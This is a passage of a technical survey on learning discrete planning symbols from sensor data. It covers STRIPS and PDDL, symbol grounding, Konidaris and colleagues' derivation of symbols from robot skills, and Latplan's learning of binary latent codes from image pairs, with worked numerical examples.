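# Learning Discrete Symbols from High-Dimensional Data with Neural and Rule-Based Learners

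## Symbols, observations and learners

Learning discrete symbols from high-dimensional data means turning long lists of measured numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a few facts that are either true or false. The subject lies between two older parts of artificial intelligence. Planning programs and logical rules work on facts like "block A is on block B" and cannot process photographs. Neural networks process photographs well, but they turn them into more lists of real numbers, which a planner cannot use as facts.

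For a long time, people connected symbols to observations by hand. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, answered English questions about a simulated table of blocks. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that words like "red" and "block" had meaning in SHRDLU because the code tied each word to a feature of the simulation. It is harder to determine whether a program can find these connections by itself, and whether the connections depend on the kind of program that finds them.

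### From pixels to atoms

Suppose a camera looks at a table with two blocks, A and B, and a gripper painted to match the background, so the gripper is invisible in the pictures. The gripper can lift A, but B never leaves the table. Each picture is a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A raw input like this is called an *observation*. There are 256 to the power 4,096 possible observations, a number with 9,865 digits, and nearly all of them look like static.

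A robot that has to move A needs far less. A *predicate* is a true-or-false test on objects, such as on(x,y), and it becomes an *atom*, a single statement about the world, once someone fills in the names: on(A,B). In their course notes for Brown University, Ewing and Greenwald (2026), in *Planning with PDDL*, describe worlds of this kind with five predicates: on, ontable, clear (nothing sits on the block), holding and handempty. Two blocks then give nine atoms, if one ignores a block sitting on itself. Four of the nine never change here, because B stays put and nothing ever lands on A. The other five allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so there are at most 32 states, and only three of those can occur:

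| The picture shows | on(A,B) | ontable(A) | holding(A) | handempty | clear(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resting on B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A resting on the table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A hanging in the air | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A *symbol* is a discrete token that stands for a set of observations or states and can be tested for equality with another token. For example, the atom on(A,B) is a symbol that stands for every picture in which A rests on B, regardless of the pile's location or the lighting. A whole row of the table is also a symbol.

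A neural network that turns a picture into facts first computes a *latent code*, a compressed internal description of the observation. For a picture of A on B, the code might be (0.97, 0.03, 0.01, 0.95, 0.04). Rounding these real numbers at 0.5 gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, which is the first row. Another discrete option is a *one-hot code*, a row of zeros with a single one whose position identifies the state, as in 100, 010 or 001. The example is simplified in that each position of the latent code corresponds to one human-readable atom, which need not be true of the code a network learns.

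### An action in STRIPS

Facts are of use to a planner once it also has a description of how actions change them. At the Stanford Research Institute, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed a way of writing this down that planners still use. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, an add list of atoms that it makes true, and a delete list of atoms that it makes false. Lifting A off B looks like this:

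```
unstack(A,B)
  preconditions:  on(A,B), handempty
  add list:       holding(A), clear(B)
  delete list:    on(A,B), handempty
```

A state *s* is the set of atoms that are true, and any atom missing from the set counts as false. If *s* contains all the preconditions, the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{delete list}) \cup \text{add list}$$

Initially, A is on B and the hand is empty, so *s* = {on(A,B), handempty}. This satisfies both preconditions of the first action. Removing the facts in its delete list leaves the empty set, and adding those in its add list gives {holding(A), clear(B)}, the third row of the table. The next action, put-down(A), requires holding(A), deletes it, and adds ontable(A) and handempty. The result is {ontable(A), handempty, clear(B)}, which still contains clear(B) even though the description of put-down(A) does not mention it.

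Letting facts survive by default was a real advance because logical descriptions of actions suffer from the *frame problem*. An action changes only a few things, and writing down everything it leaves unchanged takes a lot of work. Green's earlier system needed special axioms for whatever an action did not affect, so after each movement of the robot it might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what each action changes and assumed that the rest stays the same. Their states could contain arbitrary statements of first-order logic, not just atoms, so they used a theorem prover to check the preconditions, whereas the simpler version above needs only a lookup.

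PDDL, the standard file language for such problems, came later. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *PDDL* for a planning competition. A domain file lists the predicates and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. An action's effects include its deletions, written as (not (on a b)), so there is no separate delete list. The designers wanted the file to contain only the "physics" of a domain and no advice on which action to try when, since each planner would need different advice.

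### Representation, learner and program

A *representation* is the form in which a system stores and uses information, such as real-valued vectors, bits, rules or automata. People often confuse a representation with the program that works on it. For example, STRIPS was Nilsson and Fikes's name for a problem-solving program, but today the word usually means the program's notation. PDDL keeps notation and program separate, so any planner that supports the features a PDDL file declares can work on that file, whether a person or a program wrote it.

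In 1970, people wrote the action descriptions in the file. A *learner* is a procedure that fits a model to data, such as gradient descent, greedy search, a logic solver, or a scheme that raises its settings after a reward and lowers them after a penalty. A learner is *rule-based* if it outputs explicit logical rules, regardless of how it works internally.

The simple rule *if A is not on B, then B is clear* is enough to distinguish the representation from the learner. The data are the three rows of the table, with the first four atoms as inputs and clear(B) as the output to predict.

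Greedy search begins by choosing the best single test. Each of the four atoms can be required to be true or false, which gives eight candidates. Only "on(A,B) is false" classifies all three rows correctly, so the search stops after choosing it.

Gradient descent can train a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each atom by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that B is clear. With all weights starting at zero, the first step lowers the weight on on(A,B) and raises the weights on ontable(A) and holding(A) by the same amount. Further training makes the predictions correct but spreads the weight across several atoms. If a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights is added to the usual log-loss, the best solution has a weight of −5.14 on on(A,B), a constant of 2.94, and zeros everywhere else. The probability that B is clear is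 then 0.10 when A is on B and 0.95 when it isn't. Rounding these probabilities to 0 and 1 gives the rule that greedy search found.

A logic solver needs the task written as constraints. Each of the eight tests is either included in the if-part of the rule or left out. Every included test must hold in the two rows where B is clear, and at least one must fail in the row where B is covered. Together, the two rows where B is clear eliminate seven tests, leaving only "on(A,B) is false". The solver therefore finds the same rule and proves that no other conjunction of these tests fits the data.

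Suppose instead that the representation forbids negation. Any learner must then use two rules to express the same thing: B is clear if A is on the table, and B is clear if the gripper holds A. In this example, a small change in representation altered the output more than replacing the learner did. But the example was set up to favor this result, with only three rows, no noise, and atoms supplied in advance. With raw pixels, a huge number of rules fit the data equally well, so the learner's biases have much more influence on which one it produces.

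### Three grades of agreement

Two learners' models can be "the same" in stronger or weaker senses. The weakest is *agreement in language*, which means that both models are written in the same formal language, such as STRIPS. They can still contradict each other about every action.

*Agreement in behaviour* means that two models give the same predictions or plans. The versions of the rule with and without negation agree on all three states that can occur. They differ on an impossible state, in which A is neither on B, nor on the table, nor in the gripper. So a claim of agreement in behaviour is supported only for the states on which the models were compared.

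*Agreement in vocabulary* requires the symbols to match one to one after renaming. If a network has five unnamed atoms, z1 to z5, there are 120 ways to pair them with the five atoms of the table. The vocabularies agree if, under at least one pairing, paired atoms have the same truth value in every state.

Two systems can match in behaviour without sharing a vocabulary. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) defines a strict form of sameness, *formal equivalence*, which requires that the positions of two systems correspond one to one, that their starting positions correspond, and that whenever a move connects two positions in one system, a move connects their counterparts in the other. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, which is essentially the same game as one played with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets. Each hole on the board corresponds to one domino, so the vocabularies match as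 well. But the three block states can also be coded with two bits, as 00, 01 and 10. The states and moves of this version correspond one to one with those of the five-atom version, and every plan carries over, but no renaming turns two bits into five atoms.

### Comparability and robustness

Suppose each block is a square of 16 by 16 pixels, 150 grey levels brighter than the background. If someone turns up a lamp and all 4,096 pixels rise by 20 levels, the Euclidean distance between the pictures before and after (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 20 × √4096 = 1,280. If instead the gripper raises A by one pixel, a row of 16 pixels brightens above the block and another darkens below it, so the distance is 150 × √32, about 849. By this measure, turning up the lamp changes the picture more than raising the block does, even though only raising the block changes the facts.

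No distance threshold can fix this. If pictures closer than 1,000 count as the same state, the change in lamp brightness creates a new state but lifting the block doesn't. Sameness defined this way is also not transitive. If the lamp is turned up in two steps of 10 levels, each picture counts as the same as the one before it (distance 640), but the first and last count as different.

Sets of atoms are easier to compare than images. A change in lighting leaves the set {on(A,B), handempty} unchanged, while lifting A off B replaces it with {holding(A), clear(B)}. Equality between sets is exact and transitive, so a program can count how often it has visited a state, look up a stored plan for it, or detect that two learned rules are the same. *Comparability* is this ability to decide exactly whether two states, rules or models are the same, and so to count, match and search over them. Lists of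 real numbers can also be equal, but because of sensor noise, two photographs of an untouched table almost never produce identical lists.

In psychology, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) drew much the same distinction between discriminating and identifying. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs differ and by how much, while identifying means giving one name to a whole class of inputs and treating them as equivalent. Harnad argued that stored likenesses of horses are enough for discriminating but useless for identifying, because likenesses of different things blend into one another. Names also leave out detail, so a block balanced on the edge of B has the same atoms as a block in the middle of B. If the atoms are derived incorrectly from the pixels, comparing them is worthless even though the comparison is exact.

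*Robustness* is the degree to which a decision stays the same, or stays good, when the input is noisy, has been altered by someone, or comes from new conditions. A decision can stay the same without being good. For example, noise never changes the decision of a robot that always attempts put-down(A), but the robot attempts it even when another action would be better. Rounding a latent value protects against noise only when the value is far enough from the threshold of 0.5. A value of 0.97 would have to fall by 0.47 before the atom flipped, while a fall of 0.03 from 0.52 is enough to turn a true fact into a false one.

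### Digital representation

A *digital* representation tolerates small physical variation, whereas in an *analog* one any small change in the quantity changes what it represents. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, admitted that no machine is really discrete: "Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them. Lewis, in *Analog and Digital*, defined this precisely. A digital value depends on a physical quantity through a step function, and the quantity has to stay away from the transition points. Lavagnino, in *Digital and Analog Texts*, describes circuits that keep it away by pushing voltages towards the high or low extreme. He also describes a disk on which a one written over a zero comes out near 0.95 and a one written over a one near 1.05. The drive reads both as one. This tolerance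 is why digital copies can be perfect and why, in Turing's account, reasonably accurate knowledge of such a machine's state stays reasonably accurate any number of steps later. A latent code has no such circuitry, so its values can stay at 0.5 unless something in training pushes them away.

Some philosophers require more than discreteness for something to count as digital. Müller, in *Representation in Digital Systems*, also requires a function. A dashboard warning light that is dark because the ignition is off is not in the digital state "off", since it isn't then serving its function of indicating the engine's condition. Lewis required more for a different reason. He considered a dial that clicks through a thousand evenly spaced resistances discrete but still analog, and held that digital representation proper uses the many combinations of a few parts with few values each, as five atoms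 do. Haigh, in *Defining Digitalities I*, treats being digital as a property of how an object is read, not of the object itself. This fits latent codes fairly well, since 0.97 works as a digital value if the next program reads the rounded bit and as an analog one if it reads the number.

### The symbol grounding problem

Nothing so far explains why the atom on(A,B) should refer to blocks, since a planner would run just as well if it were called q17. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed building symbols from the bottom up, starting with feature detectors that learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input. The names "horse" and "stripes" are attached to those detectors. "Zebra" can then be defined purely by combining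 the two names, and it is connected to the world through them. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors, "though there may well be others", so his proposal does not depend on one kind of learner.

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed, arguing that it arises only because people design a symbol system first and then impose it on a robot. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that networks computing with vectors face a version of the problem too. They consider its core to be *referential* grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world that it stands for. Harnad himself thought the problem applied only to models of the mind, and saw no reason to demand intrinsic meaning from a machine that performs well without it.

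Symbols learned from a camera have some connection to the world from the start, because light from the blocks causes the pixels and the pixels cause the atoms, so the dictionary analogy does not quite fit them. The connection may be the wrong one, since a learned symbol can carry a meaning other than the one its users assume, such as a shadow that happens to appear whenever A is on B. Not every connection is worth having, and a robot's own skills can determine which symbols it needs.

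## Symbols derived from what a robot can do

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock, and it already has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and turning it. To plan with these skills, it only needs to know whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, point out that the same four facts are enough whether the robot is a dot on a small grid, a dot on a large grid, or a real machine with cameras and motors, although the skills are harder to build for a more complicated body. They turned this observation into a procedure that computes a robot's symbols from its skills.

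### Checking a plan with sets

The robot's state is a list of real numbers, such as its position and joint angles, and the robot has a fixed, finite collection of skills. Each skill has a *precondition set*, which contains the states in which the skill can run. Konidaris and colleagues assume that the robot can tell whether a skill can run right now, but not that it has a description of the whole set in advance. The *image* of a set of states *X* under a skill *o* contains every state in which the robot might end up after running *o* from somewhere in *X*:

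$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\{s' \mid P(s'\mid s,o)>0 \text{ for some } s\in X\}$$

Here *P*(*s′*|*s*,*o*) is the probability of ending in *s′* after starting in *s*.

Each skill's precondition set and image are enough to check a plan. Let Z₀ be the set of states the robot might be in now. The first skill is certain to run if Z₀ lies entirely inside its precondition set. Afterwards the robot is somewhere in the image, Z₁, so the second skill is certain to run if Z₁ lies entirely inside its own precondition set, and so on. The goal counts as a final skill that does nothing and can run only in goal states, so the same test checks whether the plan is certain to reach it.

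For example, suppose a gripper slides along a one-metre rail, and block A sits in a slot at the 40 cm mark. The state consists of two numbers, the gripper's position *x* in centimetres and the load *w* on it in grams. The gripper has three skills:

| Skill | Can run when | Changes | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | always | *x* | 38 ≤ *x* ≤ 42 |
| grasp | 37 ≤ *x* ≤ 43 and *w* < 10 | *w* | 190 ≤ *w* ≤ 210 |
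| release | 37 ≤ *x* ≤ 43 and *w* ≥ 190 | *w* | *w* < 10 |

Will reach followed by grasp work if the gripper starts empty but could be anywhere on the rail?

1. Z₀ contains all states with *w* < 10. Reach can always run, so Z₀ lies inside its precondition set.
2. Reach changes *x* and leaves *w* alone, so Z₁ contains the states with 38 ≤ *x* ≤ 42 and *w* < 10.
3. Grasp requires 37 ≤ *x* ≤ 43 and *w* < 10. Every state in Z₁ meets both requirements, so grasp can run too.

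The plan is certain to work, and it ends with 38 ≤ *x* ≤ 42 and 190 ≤ *w* ≤ 210. If the robot didn't know whether the gripper was empty, Z₀ would contain every state, Z₁ would put no limit on *w*, and the test for grasp would fail. The plan might still work, but it would no longer be certain to.

### Necessary and sufficient

The central theorem is that a robot can determine whether any given sequence of its skills is certain to run if it can represent each skill's precondition set and compute images. The proof applies the procedure above to a plan of arbitrary length. It assumes that the robot observes its full state and that the plan is a fixed sequence.

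Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, also argue that the same symbols are necessary for any method that has to work in every environment. A plan is certain to run if and only if it passes all the subset tests, so any other correct test has to express the same conditions. They concede that a different test can give the right answers in a particular environment, such as one in which every skill flips a set of bits that indicate which skills can run next, but they reply that an adversary can always construct another environment in which that test fails.

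This claim is weaker than it sounds. On the rail, describing the result of reach as 37.5 ≤ *x* ≤ 42.5 instead of 38 ≤ *x* ≤ 42 would not change the outcome of any test for grasp or release. Konidaris and colleagues allow for this. They call a model *sound* if it predicts exactly the set of states the robot could be in, and *suitable* if it may get that set wrong but is always right about which skills can run. Two suitable models can behave the same even though their symbols stand for slightly different sets.

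### From skills to a PDDL file

If a skill sends every state to its own arbitrary successor, describing its images takes infinitely many symbols, so Konidaris and colleagues restrict the kinds of skills a robot can have. A *subgoal* skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, like a controller that always drives a robot to the same doorway. With only subgoal skills, planning amounts to finding a path through a graph that has an arrow from one skill to another whenever the first skill's results lie inside the second skill's precondition set.

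Most skills of a robot with an arm change a few variables and leave the others alone, and this is also what STRIPS takes for granted. An *abstract subgoal* skill drives the variables it changes into a fixed set and doesn't touch the rest. Its image is

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\mathrm{Effect}(o)\cap \mathrm{Project}(X,o)$$

where Effect(*o*) contains all the states in which the skill can end, and Project(*X*,*o*) is *X* without its restrictions on the variables that the skill changes. All three skills on the rail are of this kind. A skill such as "walk through the door you are facing" is not, because it can end in several different rooms, but it becomes one if the robot treats each door as a separate skill.

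The conversion to PDDL begins by grouping the variables into *factors*, where a factor contains variables that exactly the same skills change. Only reach changes *x*, while grasp and release change *w*, so the rail has two factors. The program then splits each skill's effect set by factor and gives every distinct piece a name. The rail yields three symbols: p1 for 38 ≤ *x* ≤ 42, p2 for 190 ≤ *w* ≤ 210, and p3 for *w* < 10. To find the preconditions of grasp, the program tries each combination of one symbol per factor. The states satisfying both p1 and p3 all lie inside the precondition set of grasp, while those satisfying p1 and p2 do not. The result is

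```
grasp
  preconditions:  p1, p3
  add list:       p2
  delete list:    p3
```

From this point on, the planner doesn't need measurements in centimetres or grams. However, the procedure can produce exponentially many symbols. If a skill's effects on different factors depend on one another, the program needs a separate symbol for every combination of factors that a later skill might overwrite.

The symbols also take no objects as arguments, so a second block would need its own version of p2, which the robot would have to learn separately. *SkillWrapper* (2025) addresses the same problem with predicates that apply to objects, and gives conditions under which predicates invented for a given set of skills support sound and complete planning.

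### The playroom

Konidaris and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated playroom. An eye, a hand and a marker move over five objects, including a light switch, a bell and a ball. The right sequence of actions makes a monkey cry out. The playroom has 33 continuous state variables and 20 skills. They wrote the precondition and effect sets by hand as decision trees, and a short program turned these into 20 symbols and a PDDL file in about half a second.

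Making the monkey cry out takes 13 steps. Using the symbols, FF, a standard planner, found the plan in 2.8 milliseconds, while a simple breadth-first search that worked directly on the decision trees took 3.15 seconds. Part of this thousandfold difference comes from FF's more efficient search, which visited 30 states compared with 667 for the breadth-first search. Per state visited, the symbolic search was about 50 times faster.

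The method did worse when a program had to learn the sets. Konidaris and colleagues collected 5,000 positive and negative examples for each set and trained decision trees with C4.5, a greedy algorithm. To press a button, the hand must be within 0.05 units of it in each direction, and the skill that moves the hand to the button stops anywhere within that range. Because the two ranges match exactly, the subset test has no margin for error. The learned tree for pressing the green button put one of the limits at 0.0459 instead of 0.05, and errors like this make the test reject plans that always work. The simulated playroom had no sensor noise, so the error came entirely from having a finite number of examples.

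### Symbols as probability distributions

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, replaced sets with probabilities. A symbol for the outcome of a skill now names a probability distribution over states, and a precondition is a function that gives the probability that the skill can run in each state. If Z₀ is the distribution of starting states and each later Z is the distribution that results from the previous skill, the probability of completing a plan is

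$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\int P(s\in I_{o_j})\,Z_{j-1}(s)\,ds$$

where *I* with the subscript *o*ⱼ is the precondition set of the plan's *j*th skill. They proved that these two kinds of object are sufficient for computing the probability for any plan.

Suppose the position where reach stops on the rail is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. Every position is then possible, so under the set method the plan always fails the test. Under the probabilistic method, grasp can run with probability 0.87, the chance that reach stops between 37 and 43 cm. A plan that depends on ten such stops succeeds only about 24% of the time, so Konidaris and colleagues recommend skills that can start from many states and reliably end in few.

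The target language also changes to PPDDL, an extension of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities. PPDDL has no probabilistic preconditions, so the program adds an artificial atom called notfailed, which every action requires. If a skill has a 10% chance of being unable to run, its action deletes notfailed with probability 0.1, and once notfailed is deleted, no later action in the plan can run.

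The first test was the Treasure Game, in which a character climbs ladders, flips handles and finds a key to reach some treasure. The game's screen measures 528 by 528 pixels, but the learner received only nine numbers, including the positions of the character, key and treasure. The agent ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times. A clustering algorithm split its nine skills into 39 more specific ones that each approximately met the subgoal condition. For the preconditions, the learner trained support vector machines, which separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible, and converted their scores into probabilities. For the outcomes, it used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed outcome and adds the curves up. The learner produced 30 symbols and 345 action rules. Many of the rules described combinations that can't occur, such as a character standing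 inside a concrete block, but they didn't affect planning because no plan reached them. The longest problem required at least 42 skills, or about 3,800 of the game's basic moves, and an existing planner solved it in 181 milliseconds.

Konidaris and colleagues then used a real robot with two arms, a depth camera, and ten hand-programmed skills. Its task was to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The experimenters picked 167 skill executions by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. A standard compression method reduced the camera's three-dimensional picture of the room to 15 numbers, and the robot's position and joint angles supplied another 15.

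| Domain | State variables | Skills | Data | Symbols | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom | 33 | 20 | sets written by hand | 20 | 2–3 ms |
| Treasure Game | 9 | 9 | 4,000 executions | 30 | 35–181 ms |
| Bottle task | 30 | 10 | 167 executions | 12 in the learned actions | 4–5 ms |

The robot's symbols were easy to interpret, for example as "the cupboard is open" or "the gripper is empty". It had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because the bottle has to be there if it is in neither the cooler nor the gripper. When the robot had to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, switched off a light, opened the cupboard door, and then went back for the bottle. This order is right because of three constraints that nobody had written into the skills: the robot can't open a door while holding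 a bottle, the open cupboard door blocks the switch, and the light blinds the camera.

The learned model also contained mistakes. One badly compressed picture led to a rule that driving to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. The planning times exclude perception, and aligning the camera images took up to 45 seconds. The robot also needed a simple memory of whatever was hidden behind a closed door, because the theory assumes the full state is visible.

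### Does the kind of classifier matter?

In principle, the symbols don't depend on which type of learner is used. The theorem concerns sets or probabilities, however a program stores them, and the experiments used decision trees in one domain and support vector machines in another. Konidaris and colleagues chose their learning algorithms for the Treasure Game mainly because good implementations were available. A neural network trained to predict whether a skill can run could replace the support vector machine, and if both predicted perfectly, the symbols would be identical.

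The set version requires a program to be able to combine two classifiers with *and* or *or*, negate one, and check whether one accepts any state at all. Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, add that it must be able to remove a variable, as the projection step requires. With a decision tree, this means deleting some tests, but a deep network spreads its decision over thousands of weights, and there's no obvious way to delete a variable from them. The probabilistic version mostly avoids this difficulty because a program can draw sample states from the outcome symbols and run the precondition classifier on each one. The Treasure Game program did this with 100 samples at a time, and a network could classify them as easily as any other classifier.

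With finite data, however, the choice of representation can change the symbols. Oddi and colleagues trained C4.5 trees on a simulated robot's experience with six light bulbs. Using the same skills and data, they turned each tree into a set in two ways, by keeping only the tests in the tree and by drawing the tightest box around the positive examples.

In one world, touching the sixth bulb switches off all the others. The trees gave six symbols, one for each bulb being on. The boxes gave eleven, the same six plus one for each of the first five bulbs being off.

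In another world, touching bulb 1 lights bulbs 1 and 2. The tree could tell the states before the skill from those after it by bulb 1 alone, so it ignored bulb 2. But the skill also changes bulb 2, and the conversion program deletes any old fact about a variable that a skill changes. The resulting PDDL action switched bulb 2 off instead of on, an error the boxes avoided.

The boxes did worse in a third world, where they added a needless requirement that bulb 2 be on before bulb 4 could light. The vocabularies were identical this time, and only the rules differed. The extra requirement is harmless because bulb 4 needs bulb 3, which can come on only after bulb 2, and the robot cannot turn bulb 2 off.

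Both versions also missed that bulb 1 in the third world lights only while bulb 2 is off. The conversion creates symbols only from the effects of skills, and no skill there switches a bulb off, so neither model had a symbol for "off". Similarly, on the rail without the release skill, the program would never create p3, and the planner could not use grasp even with an empty gripper. A better classifier wouldn't help, but adding symbols for the starting state should.

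One can also accept imperfect symbols and check the plans made with them. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), a learned model predicts the continuous effects of each action. If its predictions don't confirm a symbolic plan, the system searches through continuous states instead.

### Different skills, different symbols

Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that moves around a room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If they instead take it along a wall until it reaches a corner, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner", even though the room and the learner are the same.

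Konidaris and colleagues consider this natural, because symbols are useful to a robot only insofar as they improve its actions. But a robot with only subgoal skills can't plan for a goal narrower than the results of its skills, so the wall-centre robot can't plan to stand in a corner. Programmers who have to choose the skills also indirectly choose the symbols. The theory makes that choice easier to check, because programmers can run a skill to see whether it works, but they have no comparable test for a hand-written list of symbols.

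The early versions had a more practical weakness, which *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2018) calls a major shortcoming. Their symbols referred to positions in one particular environment, so an agent that had learned about ladders on one level of the Treasure Game had to start again on the next. James and colleagues instead defined the symbols over what the agent senses around itself, so that "standing above a ladder" means the same thing on every level. In their version of the game, the agent sensed the nine tiles nearest the character.

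Such a symbol doesn't specify which ladder, and planning requires that information. James and colleagues therefore cluster the places where each skill ends, number the clusters, and record which number leads to which. The general rule carries over to a new level, so the agent has to learn only the numbers. They compared the two approaches on seven levels, collecting data on each until the model assigned an average probability of at least 0.75 to a set of real two-step plans. With the old symbols, the amount of data needed rose in proportion to the number of levels. With the portable ones, it rose more slowly but never levelled off, which James and colleagues attribute to the agent's random exploration. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) proves that portable symbols are sufficient for planning when combined with information about the specific task.

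Fixed skills are also too rigid for many jobs. A skill for throwing a ball, for example, should take an angle, which can have infinitely many values. Ames, Thackston and Konidaris proved in *Learning Symbolic Representations for Planning with Parameterized Skills* that the number of symbols needed for *n* skills still grows only with *n*². For each pair of skills, the planner has to store only the setting of the first that makes the second most likely to be able to run. They assume that a skill's outcome depends on its setting and not on where it started, so choosing the best setting for one step can't make a later step less likely to work. In a game modelled on Angry Birds, 10,000 random shots produced 16 symbols, and a planner took 4.5 milliseconds to find a way to knock down all the walls. A robot that had to put a cup into a coffee machine and press the button found its four-step plan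 in 0.22 seconds.

### The skill-symbol loop

If skills determine symbols, new skills require new symbols, and a robot can look for further skills among the new, simpler states. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposes alternating between finding skills and deriving symbols. It demonstrates this with a taxi that carries a passenger around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are depots. The original problem has 650 states. Skills for driving to each depot reduce it to 20 states, and skills for delivering the passenger to each depot, built from the driving skills, reduce it to 4. A planner starts at the most abstract level and moves down if it can't express the request there.

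Konidaris timed three requests. For comparison, he also gave the planner the new skills without the new states:

| Request | Loop (skills and symbols) | Skills only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger from the blue depot to the red one | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| The same, with the taxi ending at the yellow depot | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Take the passenger to a square without a depot | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

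Skills alone cut the time for the first two requests by less than half, so most of the gain came from having fewer states. None of it came from replacing real numbers with symbols, because the taxi problem was already discrete. The third request needed a distinction that both abstract levels left out, so the planner spent time ruling out those levels and finished slightly later than it would have without them.

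In this loop, the robot's skills determine its symbols, and Konidaris designed the taxi's skills by hand. The robot with the light bulbs acquired its own skills by noticing events, such as a bulb lighting up, and practising until it could reliably repeat them. *Symskill* (2025) learns symbols and skills together. Other learners derive symbols from pairs of pictures taken before and after an action, without starting from skills.

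## Planning symbols learned from images by a neural network

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, introduced Latplan, a system that learns planning symbols only from pairs of unlabeled images showing a scene before and after an action. The data does not identify the action or indicate that the images show a tile puzzle. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper with the same main title, rebuilt much of the system so that it produces a PDDL file that an ordinary planner can use.

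### Turning a picture into bits

Latplan begins with an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and the decoder redraws the image from that code alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. The decoder can redraw a scrambled puzzle correctly only if the code contains the arrangement of the tiles, even though training uses no description of the tiles.

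Most autoencoders encode images as real numbers, but a planner needs zeros and ones. Rounding the numbers after training works badly because the decoder was never trained to reconstruct images from zeros and ones. Rounding them during training fails because gradient descent depends on how the error changes when a number changes slightly, and such a small change almost never alters the rounded value. The gradient is then zero, so the encoder learns nothing.

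Asai and Fukunaga got around this with *Gumbel-Softmax*, a smooth approximation to a random choice. If there are *C* options, the encoder outputs *C* real scores, written *l*, and the next layer computes

$$z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{l+g}{\tau}\right),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. As the temperature τ approaches zero, *z* approaches a one-hot code. The version for a single bit, *Binary Concrete*, needs only one score:

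$$z=\sigma\left(\frac{l+\log u-\log(1-u)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the encoder gives a bit the score 1.5 and the random number is 0.4. The noise is then −0.41, which brings the sum to 1.09. *z* is 0.55 at a temperature of 5, 0.90 at 0.5, and 0.99998 at 0.1. The gradient of *z* with respect to the score is *z*(1 − *z*)/τ, or 0.05, 0.18 and 0.0002 respectively, so the encoder can learn at the first two temperatures but hardly at all at the third. Asai and colleagues lowered the temperature gradually from 5 to 0.5, so the code started soft and ended nearly binary.

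With the same score but a random number of 0.1, the sum is −0.70, and the bit comes out near 0 instead of 1. A score of 1.5 gives a 1 in about 82% of draws, and a score of 0 gives a 1 in half of them. The decoder can't redraw a picture from bits that change at random, so training pushes the scores of useful bits away from zero. After training, Latplan removes the noise and sets each bit to 1 if its score is positive.

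### Forcing transitions into STRIPS form

The simplest version of Latplan created one action for each pair of images. If the code changes from 0011 to 0101, the action applies only to the code 0011, and it sets the second bit to 1 and the third to 0. The resulting model contains only the transitions shown in the image pairs.

Asai and Fukunaga also trained a network to sort transitions into kinds of action and predict the next code. It could predict moves it had never seen, but it was a black box, without the explicit preconditions and effects that planners need. Asai and colleagues report that translating such a network into PDDL with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, produced a file too large for modern planners. The network could make an action's effects depend on the current state in arbitrarily complicated ways, and each dependence needed more rules.

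The 2021 version prevents this by restricting the network. One part looks at both images and chooses one of up to 6,000 action labels with Gumbel-Softmax. Another part, which Asai and colleagues call *Back-to-Logit*, predicts the next code from the current one:

$$z'=\mathrm{BC}_\tau\left(m(z)+e_a\right)$$

BC is the Binary Concrete function, and *m* is an increasing function that turns each bit back into a real number. The vector *e* contains one learned number per bit for action *a*, and these numbers don't depend on the current state.

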